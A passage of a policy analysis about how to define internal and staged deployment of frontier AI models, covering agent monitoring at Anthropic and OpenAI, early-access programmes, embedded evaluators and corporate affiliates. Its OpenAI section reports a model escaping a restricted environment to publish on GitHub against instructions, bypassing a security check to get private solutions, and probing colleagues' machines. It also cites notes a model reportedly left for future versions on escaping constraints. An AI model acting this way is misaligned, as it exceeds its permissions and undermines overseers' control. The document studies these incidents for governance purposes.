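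Access-based definitions can also miss the most important date. If a company opens a model to its staff as a chatbot on Monday, and on Friday connects it to the computers that train its models, then under Meta's definition internal deployment began on Monday and Friday's change was not a new deployment. Stix and colleagues could treat Friday's version as a new system, but only if the new connection is a big enough difference.

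### How many agents Anthropic and OpenAI run

Anthropic published figures on its own agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, as Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from that platform, each running agent averaged about 1,100 decisions a day, too many for an employee to approve one by one.

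An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or roughly 21,000. Another system checks agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those go to a person. Employees provide some further supervision because they see what their own agents produce, but they have limited time for it. According to The Decoder, human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June.

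Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

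These percentages are less reliable than they look. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so Claude was judging how much of the work Claude had led. Some outside evidence comes from METR's investigation, which found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, as The Indian Express reported. That fits ratings that put a quarter of the work at AL4 and none at AL5. But outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

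In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, they had worked less in total than the humans. OpenAI's count of how many agents a researcher ran at once included those that other agents had started, so chains like the engineer's are already part of ordinary work there.

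Over the previous six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI said people still set its research priorities.

The company published newer figures in November, in a second report titled *Research acceleration*. It estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. It also varied a lot with the kind of work:

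- monitoring training runs: 79%
- launching training runs: 35%
- writing code for the software that runs finished models: 25%

Without help, agents did best at watching a training run, a job that a company would naturally leave to them all night.

The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at OpenAI's list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. These dollar figures measure how much the agents run. The success rates come closer to measuring what the agents achieve, but at least in the September report they depended on an AI classifier, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, partly relied on AI to assess AI.

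The two companies' figures can't be combined, because one counts agents running at a time and the other counts agents' working days. But neither company described the change by counting employees with access. At Anthropic, that count would probably have shown little of the rise from less than 1% to 26%, since its engineers were already using Claude in February.

### The model that OpenAI paused and brought back

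In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that this was the long-running model it had withdrawn from its staff and later redeployed.

OpenAI described the model's status as "limited, monitored internal use", and also called this an internal deployment. Customers never had access to it.

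OpenAI gave two main examples of the model acting outside its instructions. The first involved a public benchmark in which competitors try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told its model to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked competitors to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Earlier models had given up when faced with the restricted environment, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and then published its method.

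OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen it, so switching off its model could not take back the result. Six later record-setting entries cited the submission, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced while another company was testing that model.

In the other example, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem. A security check blocked the first attempt, and the model found a way around the check. It disclosed this in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long task can look acceptable even if nobody would have approved the outcome.

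Before it restored access, OpenAI made several changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole session instead of single actions, and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model searched for a resource that had disappeared and tried but failed to connect to other employees' machines. The replay is encouraging but limited evidence because, as OpenAI acknowledged, the model doesn't necessarily misbehave the same way twice.

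By 20 July, staff had been using the model again for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Transformer reported that no law had required the company to pause the model, and calculated that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

Under an access-based definition, the company deployed the model, withdrew it and deployed it again. That description is accurate, but it leaves out how closely the company monitored the model, which differed between the two deployments. The same employees could have had access both times. OpenAI also says the GitHub incident happened during "an internal evaluation", so that run would not count as deployment under the purpose test.

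### Users, permissions and standing operation

A definition could deal with agents in at least three ways. It could count each agent as a user. It could treat granting permissions to an agent as the act of deployment. Or it could create a separate category for standing operation, in which an agent keeps working without a person approving each task.

One way to compare these proposals is to apply them to an agent that watches a company's training runs and restarts any that crash. The company pauses the agent every night, later makes 500 copies of it, and then replaces its underlying model with a newer one. Under a good definition, the nightly pause should make no difference. The copying should matter, because 500 agents can do far more damage than one, and the model change should require a new check, because the agent may behave differently afterward.

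One advantage of **counting each agent as a user** is that companies already know how to manage users. They give each one an account, limit what it can open and log what it does. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access to internal systems, based on what people need and possibly on security clearance. A company could sort its agents into similar tiers. Anthropic's safety policy already treats AI systems somewhat like staff for security purposes. Under it, Anthropic plans to look for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

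If users are defined by their accounts rather than by running programs, an agent that is paused every night is still a user, just as an employee is still an employee after going home. If the company makes 500 copies of the agent, they count as 500 new users, so the company at least has to record them.

However, counting each agent as a user soon becomes uninformative. If each agent on Anthropic's main platform ran for an hour, 30,000 running at a time would add up to about 22 million users in August. 500 identical copies are also likely to make the same mistake at the same time, whereas among 500 employees, someone might notice that an instruction was harmful and refuse to follow it.

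A worse problem arises when a company replaces the model behind an existing account. The new model gets the old one's access, but the company has no new user to report because the account is the same.

**Treating the grant of permissions as deployment** sets the deployment date at the point when the danger increases. In the earlier example, the company would have deployed the agent on Friday, when it connected the model to its training computers. Permissions are already a sensible way to grade internal access, and a grant normally leaves a record of who approved it. If an agent gets access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's model did when it reached GitHub, this counts as an incident rather than a new deployment.

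The agent keeps its permissions during the nightly pause, so its deployment continues. When a login expires each night and renews automatically, a rule would have to ignore the interruption. If the company withdraws the permissions because something went wrong, giving them back is a new deployment and needs a new check. OpenAI did roughly this with its long-running model.

Whether the 500 copies count as new deployments depends on how they log in. If they all share the original agent's login, the company has granted no new access, but if each has its own, the company has made 500 deployments in a few seconds. The same problem arises when an agent passes its permissions to a helper. A rule could avoid it by requiring each grant of access to state how many copies may run and whether the agent may start other agents. The person who approves the grant would then be responsible for all the copies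 and any agents they start.

A similar fix is needed for new models. A company that grants permissions to "the training monitor" can replace the model behind it without fresh approval, unless the grant has to name the model. Requiring approval for each replacement wouldn't be a heavy burden. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so a company that always switched to its latest model would have had to renew its grants about once a month.

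**Standing operation**, in which an agent keeps working without a request for each task, comes closest to what is new about these agents. An engineer who asks for a repair has decided that it should happen, but nobody decides on each repair made by an agent that monitors training. A separate category for standing operation would allow stricter supervision of the monitoring agent without extra paperwork for the engineer.

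It is hard to specify who must approve what. Anthropic's automated monitor checks every action in advance. If a machine's approval is enough, none of the 30,000 agents on the company's main platform would fall into the category, but if a person must approve every action, almost all of them probably would. OpenAI also found that approving single actions is a weak safeguard. A better test is whether a person chose the task. A company could then not escape the category by having an employee press a restart button each morning, because the employee would not be choosing the tasks.

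An agent meets the condition of standing operation if it runs without case-by-case approval, regardless of how many copies the company makes or which model it uses. One such agent belongs to the category, and so do 501 of them running on a much more capable model.

| Definition | The company pauses the agent overnight | It makes 500 copies | It replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent is a user | Same user | 500 new users | Same user |
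| A grant of permissions is deployment | Deployment continues | Depends on whether the copies share a login | New deployment only if the grant names the model |
| Standing operation is a category | No change | No change | No change |
| Access to the model, as in most existing definitions | No change | No change | New deployment, if this is the model's first use inside the company |

The older definitions are worth keeping because they handle a new model better than any of these proposals does without repairs. A regulator could date a model's first deployment inside a company from when access begins, and treat each later grant of important permissions as a further deployment that needs its own check. The strictness of the conditions could then depend on standing operation. For example, a grant to an agent that works without case-by-case approval might expire after 30 days unless somebody renews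 it. Individual accounts for agents would still be useful for tracing what each agent did, but not for measuring how much the company uses AI.

### Where one agent ends and another begins

All of these definitions assume that someone can identify a distinct agent. Kwon and Casper doubt this. They argue that regulators usually deal with products that have "stable boundaries", partly because customers need a version that keeps working the same way. Internal systems have no such customers. Engineers can retrain, connect and copy them continuously, and the systems can change one another. Kwon and Casper describe the result as "a node in an evolving network" instead of a discrete product.

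Suppose an agent that monitors training runs improves the shared program for restarting crashed runs, and 40 other agents use the same program. Those agents now behave differently, although nobody has changed their models or permissions. If the monitor may also launch training runs, one of those runs could produce the model that later replaces the one the monitor runs on.

Even replacing a model might not undo everything it did. Transformer cites a Reuters report that a model used inside OpenAI left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. A new model that read such notes might act on them, and testing the new model alone would not reveal this.

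One partial solution is to define a deployment by the human decision behind it instead of by the software. Every agent in a chain exists because a person gave permissions to the first one, so a regulator could treat all the agents that descend from that grant as a single deployment, however many there are and however briefly each one runs. The engineer's month of repairs would then be one deployment with one responsible person, and the company could report its size in working hours or computing power.

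This assigns responsibility but doesn't capture all of an agent's influence. The 40 agents that use the altered program descend from other grants, so the company would also need a record of which agent changed what. Anthropic's safety policy includes a plan, which it calls "eyes on everything", to record critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for threats. The plan is tied to a threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner, Anthropic determined in November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. In the same filing, it warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work. If that happened, the company might still know who approved the first agent in a chain, but it could no longer tell a regulator everything the chain had changed.

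## Early access for testers, partners and governments

Developers give selected outsiders access to a frontier model before its general release, a practice known as staged external access. Whether this counts as deployment depends mostly on what the outsiders do with the model.

### What the outsiders do

*Evaluators* use a model to learn about it. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test unfinished versions of its models. According to OpenAI, these teams use their own methods and reach their own assessment of a capability or risk. For GPT-5, they examined how well the model could plan laboratory work and attack computers, among other things.

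*Trusted testers* try an early version on realistic tasks and tell the developer what works and what doesn't.

*Partners* use the model for their own business, and may never tell the developer much about it.

*Governments* can do any of these. An agency might measure whether a model helps people make weapons, comment on an early version, or use it to defend its own networks.

Suppose a developer gives a new model to 300 security researchers, who try to make it misbehave and throw away everything it writes. It also gives one login to an insurance company, which uses the model to settle claims. A rule based on headcount would give more weight to the researchers' access, even though only the insurer relies on the model and its policyholders will suffer if the model makes mistakes.

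The purpose test, which separates testing from deployment inside a company, also works for outsiders. Their access counts as deployment if they would want the output even if nobody learned anything about the model, which is true of the insurer but not the researchers. The number of people with access still matters for security, because each login is another one a thief could steal. The type of access matters too, and a matrix from RUSI, a British defence think tank, matches types of evaluator access to risks (RUSI, 2026).

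Trusted testers are the hardest group to classify. A law firm might use an early model to draft real contracts and send the developer weekly comments. The purpose test counts this as deployment because the firm keeps the contracts. But California's SB 53 excludes access for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model, so the developer could argue that it gave the firm access mainly to get the comments.

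### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic instead offered it to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic noted in the model's system card that its safety policy had not required the restriction.

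The recipients were a slightly broader group than the Big Tech and cybersecurity firms that Nolan (2026) described. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations had access. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

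The partners scanned their own code for vulnerabilities. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many also used the model to write patches and to check new software before releasing it.

Anthropic's terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. The model was available through Anthropic's own interface and three cloud platforms, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Divided equally among the first 50 or so partners, that would be $2 million each, enough for 16 billion output tokens. According to Microsoft's platform listing, *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*, customers paid by credit card and couldn't use Microsoft's own cloud credits.

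The partners also had fewer restrictions than the public would have had, and in this respect they were closer to employees than to ordinary customers. Anthropic used automated classifiers to monitor three categories of use, from building computer worms to ordinary searches for vulnerabilities, but didn't use them to block anything. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the worst category completely and much of the middle one.

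On the day of the announcement, Anthropic published its first system card for a model that wasn't generally available. The card covered dangerous capabilities, alignment and the problems staff ran into during internal use. Anthropic published a technical post on hacking and an update on the risk from misalignment alongside it.

The card also reports that METR, Epoch AI and unnamed government organisations tested the model before its release. In one outside test, the model had to rediscover five key insights from an unpublished machine learning project. It found four, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had very little time, so the model might have done better with more time. Anthropic also gave outside reviewers some details about the research behind the model that it considered too sensitive to publish.

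The evaluators therefore produced findings about Mythos Preview, while the partners used the model to produce findings about their own software. The partners would have wanted those findings from any tool that could produce them.

### Three ways to classify the same access

Acharya and Delaney's exception for a few outside experts, Meta's "limited deployment" of a final version to vetted outsiders, and SB 53's exclusion give different results for the same access:

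| Who has the model | Acharya and Delaney | Meta's terms | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few evaluators with an unfinished snapshot | Still internal | Development | Not deployment |
| The same evaluators with the final version | Still internal | Limited deployment, read literally | Not deployment |
| About 50 Glasswing partners | Probably no longer internal | Limited deployment | Deployment |
| About 200 Glasswing partners | No longer internal | Limited deployment | Deployment |
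| One company using the model for its own work | Unclear | Limited deployment, if the version is final | Deployment |

The definitions disagree because they use different criteria. Acharya and Delaney's depends on how many people have access, Meta's on whether the model is finished and the recipients are trustworthy, and California's on the purpose of the access. Only California's criterion distinguishes giving access to METR from giving it to a bank. Because "a few" has no upper limit, Acharya and Delaney's definition doesn't determine when Mythos Preview stopped being internal.

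California's exclusion clearly doesn't cover Glasswing, even though Anthropic described the model as a "research preview" and promised to share what it learned. Anthropic wrote that it had released the model to partners "to prioritize its use for cyber defense", and the partners wanted to secure their code, so the result is the same whether the legal test is the developer's purpose or the recipient's. Assuming Mythos Preview is above the law's compute threshold, Anthropic owed a transparency report as soon as the first partner had access for this work. The system card could serve as that report if no partner started before it was published.

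Meta's framework would have required less, since it doesn't call for a public report on a limited deployment, even one to 200 organisations. Meta would still have to assess the remaining risk beforehand, and if it later released the model, its report would describe the earlier deployment. California's law would, however, require a public report for any Meta model above the threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

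OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and planned to make it available to paying ChatGPT users and through its API "over the coming days". Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first.

For Astra, the restriction mainly meant that other users waited a few days for access. Under California's definition, deployment began when the first outside organisation could use the model for its own work, but a report ready for the public launch would have been only days late. The difference between this definition and one based on public release is much larger when a restriction has no end date, because the public release might never happen. Argon's announcement alone doesn't establish its deployment date under SB 53, which depends on whether the first recipients were testing the model or using it for their own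 work.

Axios reported that OpenAI would also limit Astra's most powerful hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, so public access to the model would not include them.

Anthropic has made a similar division permanent. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to organisations it had already approved for Mythos Preview (Quartz, 2026). By November it was selling Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and life scientists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it has the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas.

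"Early access" is a misleading name for this arrangement, because the vetted customers get the same model as the public at the same time, with fewer restrictions. Meta is considering something similar for biology and chemistry capabilities, and sees potential benefits in letting trusted researchers use them with reduced safeguards. In both cases, a regulator that asked only whether a model was public would miss the riskier version.

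### Testing by governments, and use by governments

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both formerly called AI safety institutes, test models before release. OpenAI described its work with them, under their older names, in answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI also reported that outside assessors of its o3 model had access to early snapshots as well as candidates for the final version. Testing an early snapshot leaves time to change the model, while testing a final candidate shows more about what customers will get.

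The government organisations assessed Mythos Preview for hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic included their results in its overall risk assessment. This work is evaluation by any reasonable definition, and a government laboratory that does the same work as METR should be treated the same way.

But a government can also be a customer. Suppose the UK institute wants to know whether a new model can break into a hospital's network. It builds a copy of the network, and the model gets in through a flaw that the real network also has, which the hospital then fixes. This is still a test, because the institute ran the model to measure it and would have been just as interested in reporting that the model failed to get in.

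The hospital is impressed and asks the agency for a scan every month. The model is then doing security work and no longer needs to be measured. Testing has become deployment, even if the same officials run the same model on the same computer. The change came when the agency ran the model again for the sake of the result, not when the first test proved useful.

Under SB 53, a government agency separate from the developer would ordinarily be a third party. If a spy agency moved from testing an unreleased model to using it on real targets, the developer would have deployed the model and would have to publish a transparency report, which could reveal that the model exists. The developer and the agency would therefore both have a motive to keep calling the work a test.

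It could also be difficult to prove otherwise. The developer has logs if the agency uses the model through the developer's servers, but may not know what the agency does with the weights if it runs them on its own secure machines. A developer could reduce the problem by giving the agency separate agreements and logins for tests and for operations.

The United States has relied heavily on voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, the leading developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Those auditors are private bodies, so the pledge is separate from any testing by government agencies.

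The US government has also decided who else may use a model. In 2026 it issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government approved. Approving a list of customers involves neither testing nor using the model, so it shouldn't count as government access.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

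In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Apollo Research agrees with METR that testing only the final version comes too late to prevent damage inside the company. It adds that much depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every agent, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research had an interest in making this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and signed up with OpenAI within two months. But the Hugging Face break-in supports its first two points. A test of the final version couldn't have prevented the break-in,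 which happened much earlier.

The access that evaluators have actually received varies a great deal:

| Evaluator and company | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no prior approval of reports |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Embedded evaluation, led by its AI business Faculty | Anthropic pays for the work |
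| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access", with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses the staff it can interview and may withhold information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
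| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysing and debugging models during training | "Deep access"; mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may redact only limited information from their reports, such as customer data and certain details of a model's architecture.

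OpenAI's pilot began on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for a secure on-site workspace, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. According to OpenAI, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may see snapshots, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

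Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same criticism more sharply, and objects particularly to OpenAI's control over who sits on many of the teams. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is more balanced. It welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

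These people have insider access to the model but don't work for the company that developed it. If a definition strictly requires exclusive access, a deployment oddly stops counting as internal once outsiders can use the model, whether they are METR's six employees at Anthropic or a single expert with a login. Yet a thief who stole one of their laptops might get as much as from an employee's, and a company that left them out of its access log would understate its exposure.

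Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on OpenAI's alignment evaluations. An evaluator who works on site but sees only approved material is closer to an ordinary outside tester than to an employee, so the label "embedded" doesn't settle whether access is internal either.

SB 53 generally handles embedded evaluators well, because they are there to evaluate models. Goodfire's debugging isn't purely evaluation, but it would fall under "developing". However, evaluators now also use AI agents for their own analysis, as METR did after the Hugging Face incident, and this use is harder to classify. If METR's staff at Anthropic used an unreleased Claude model to search the company's records for evidence about a different model, they would be using the unreleased model for its output, as any employee would, rather than evaluating it.

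On a literal reading, Anthropic would then have deployed the unreleased model to a third party by letting six evaluators use it as a research assistant, and would have to publish a report on it. Legislators surely did not intend that. It is more sensible to treat embedded evaluators as insiders for any model they use as a tool, and to count that use as internal, with all the duties that internal use carries. Their tests of other models would still count as evaluation.

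Classification has to depend on the type of access, not on the organisation that has it, and Accenture is an example of why. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one of the things an evaluator needs, and rules out equity in the company under evaluation. But Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Regardless of the conflict of interest, an Accenture consultant who uses Claude for a client is not evaluating it, even if a colleague is.

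### Customers relabelled as testers

One weakness of a purpose test is that a company can declare whatever purpose it needs. A developer could give an unreleased model to 60 banks for fraud detection, call the arrangement an "evaluation programme", and send each bank a short monthly questionnaire. If regulators accept that label, the developer hasn't deployed the model under California law and owes no transparency report. A test based on the number of people with access would at least be harder to dispute.

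But a headcount rule would also require a report for a large, genuine safety test, and would let a developer serve a few very big customers without one. It makes more sense to keep the purpose test and look for evidence of the developer's real purpose. Glasswing is a useful example because much about it is public and Anthropic never claimed that the partners were only testers.

*Payment* is the easiest thing to check. Customers normally pay the developer, whereas evaluators work at their own expense or receive a fee. The price of Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners was two and a half times what the public later paid for Fable 5, which suggests that the partners were customers. But payment isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's credits meant that some partners might pay little or nothing while using the model heavily, and an independent evaluator may have to buy tokens.

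*Duration* is weaker evidence of whether access is really for testing. Transluce has access for six weeks and Apollo Research for four months, and a "test" that runs for years with no planned end deserves suspicion. But some risks only appear over long periods, and an evaluator that assesses every new model a company trains would have good reason to keep its access.

The best evidence is *use in production*, meaning that the outsider's own products or operations depend on the model. A regulator could ask the banks whether they block payments on the model's advice, and ask the developer what it has learned from the questionnaires. A real evaluation should have a test plan and produce findings about the model. Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before release, so the model became part of how they made their products.

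Losing access to a model can disrupt customers who rely on it more than evaluators who are testing it. When Mythos 5 became unavailable in 2026, Anthropic apologised for the "disruption to our customers". A bank that uses a model to detect fraud has to find a replacement the same day, while an evaluator is left with an unfinished report.

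## Access for affiliates, investors and contractors

Most definitions of internal deployment refer to "the organisation", "the company" or "the developer" without specifying who that includes. It is therefore unclear whether deployment is still internal when the model's users work for the developer's parent company, a large investor or a staffing agency.

### Four ways to draw the edge

Suppose a developer opens a new model to 1,000 people (the numbers are invented):

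- 600 work for the developer itself.
- 150 work for subsidiaries that the developer set up to employ staff abroad.
- 100 work for a sister company, which has the same parent.
- 50 work for another company that the parent's controlling founder owns personally.
- 60 work for an investor with 24% of the developer's shares.
- 40 are contractors.

A *legal entity* is a company that the law treats as a person, able to own property and sign contracts. If "the organisation" means one legal entity, 600 people have internal access. The number rises to 850 if it means the *corporate group*, which is a parent company and the companies it controls.

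California's SB 53 defines an *affiliate* of a company as a person that controls it, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. This definition adds the founder's other company, bringing the total to 900. SB 53 doesn't define *control*, which roughly means the power to direct a company's decisions. A majority of the votes normally gives an owner control, but a smaller shareholder might get it through board seats or vetoes. If the investor had enough of these rights, it might also be an affiliate, and the total would be 960. None of these totals includes the contractors.

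Defining the organisation as a single legal entity is too narrow. An engineer in Dublin may be employed by a local subsidiary but share a manager and a codebase with colleagues in San Francisco. When Pistillo discusses a developer that gives staff in its EU offices access to a system, he treats those staff as the developer's own, as anyone at the company would.

### Is a sister company a third party in California?

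SB 53's definition of deployment depends on the term "third party", which the act doesn't define. The best argument for treating sister companies as third parties is that the legislature mentioned affiliates when it wanted to cover a whole group. The act counts affiliates' revenue towards the size threshold for large developers, but its definition of deployment doesn't mention them. The act also defines a frontier developer as "a person" that trains a model, and a sister company is a different person. Courts must interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes, which include greater transparency, and counting sister companies' access as deployment would lead to more public reports.

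However, the act counts affiliates' revenue, which suggests that the legislature saw the group as one business. The act also uses "third parties" for the outsiders who assess a developer's risks. If affiliates are third parties and the term has the same meaning throughout, a developer could count a sister company's review as a third-party assessment, which would defeat much of the point of having one. And if every other legal entity is a third party, giving the Dublin engineer a login to help with payroll software is a deployment.

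The wording slightly favours treating a sister company as a third party. That works well if the sister company uses the model for its own business, but badly if a subsidiary exists only to employ the developer's staff.

If the sister company is a third party, the developer must publish a transparency report. Otherwise, the sister company's use belongs in a large developer's confidential summaries to the state. A developer could try to avoid both by arguing that a sister company isn't a third party but that its use isn't "internal" either. An amendment classifying affiliates' use as either internal or third-party would close this gap.

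### Supply within a group under EU law

The EU's AI Act defines a provider as a natural or legal person or other body, so the organisation appears at first to be a single legal entity. The Act's market terms depend on "supply", which it doesn't define. Pistillo therefore turns to the *Blue Guide* (2022), the European Commission's guidance on product law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The guide predates the AI Act and mostly concerns physical products, but the Act grew out of the same body of law.

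According to the Blue Guide, making a product available requires an offer or agreement "between two or more legal or natural persons" to transfer ownership, possession or any other right. The agreement can be verbal and free of charge, and the product doesn't have to be handed over. A verbal agreement between two sister companies could therefore count as supply.

A company that keeps a model to itself does not supply it to another company. The EU's Blue Guide has long excluded products that a manufacturer makes for its own use from what counts as "placing on the market". However, the law firm Cooley noted in *The New Blue: EU Updates Key Blue Guide to Products Laws* (2022) that the 2022 edition also has a passage about employees that appears to conflict with this exclusion.

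A developer could reply that the model never left the business. EU competition law often treats a parent and the companies it controls as a single undertaking, and a court might do the same here. But the AI Act defines a provider in terms of persons, so the developer would be asking the court to apply a concept from another area of law.

Whether sharing with an affiliate counts as placing on the market matters little for AI *systems*, because the provider's own use in the Union already counts as putting into service. The Blue Guide notes that some product laws, such as those on machinery, treat own use as equivalent to placing on the market, but the AI Act has no such rule for general-purpose *models*. Sharing a model with a subsidiary in Paris might therefore place it on the market, while sharing it with a Paris branch of the same company might not, even though the people, work and risk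 could be identical. The Commission's guidelines reduce this difference by also treating a model as placed on the market when it is used in internal processes that are essential to a product for outsiders.

It can also be unclear which company is the provider. The European Commission's FAQ describes the provider as the entity that develops a model, *or has one developed*, and places it on the market under its own name. Under California's law, the developer is the person that trains the model. If one company in a group trains a model and another sells it, the company that counts as the organisation may differ between the two laws.

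### Alphabet and SpaceX

Alphabet owns Google, which includes Google DeepMind. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, is a separate business under Alphabet. In a footnote, Pistillo gives an example of internal deployment in which both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs use AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures. This example fits a definition based on the corporate group, but it fits less well with his description of internal deployment as use "within the provider itself", unless the provider is all of Alphabet.

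AlphaFold isn't a general-purpose model, so SB 53 doesn't cover it. But suppose Isomorphic's chemists used an unreleased Gemini model to design drugs. Google would gain nothing directly from their work, and the chemists would be using the model much as any other drug company would. If they instead helped Google DeepMind find faults in the model, California's exclusion for evaluation would apply whether or not they were third parties. The terms on which Isomorphic can use unreleased Gemini models don't appear to be public.

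AlphaEvolve is a harder case because Google DeepMind built it and Google used it to schedule work in its data centres. Google DeepMind depends on those data centres to train its models, so this scheduling served both.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX has also bought Cursor, which makes coding software. If Elon Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX before they combined, they were already affiliates under California's definition, even without a common parent company.

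Suppose Cursor's engineers used an unreleased Grok model as customers before the purchase and kept using it afterward, with the same logins and for the same product. Under a definition based on control, the deployment would change from external to internal on the day the sale closed, even though nobody's access had changed. It isn't clear from public information whether Cursor has such access, or on what terms.

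### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's internal models

Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and its contract with OpenAI once contained a rule specifically about internal deployment. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced in October of that year divided OpenAI's intellectual property into two parts:

| What the rights covered | How long Microsoft kept them |
|---|---|
| Models and products, including models created after artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Through 2032 |
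| "Research IP", the confidential methods used to develop models and systems | Through 2030, or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI, if that came first |

Research IP included "models intended for internal deployment or research only". Microsoft therefore still had rights to models that OpenAI kept internal, but keeping a model internal shortened those rights by two years or more. The announcement doesn't define "internal deployment", and the test depends on what the model is intended for, which OpenAI is best placed to know and can change.

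Such labels can change. OpenAI, for example, relabelled the main model in the Hugging Face break-in from "pre-release" to "internal-only". Those labels came from incident reports rather than the contract, but under the October terms a similar change of plan could have moved a model from one row of the table to the other.

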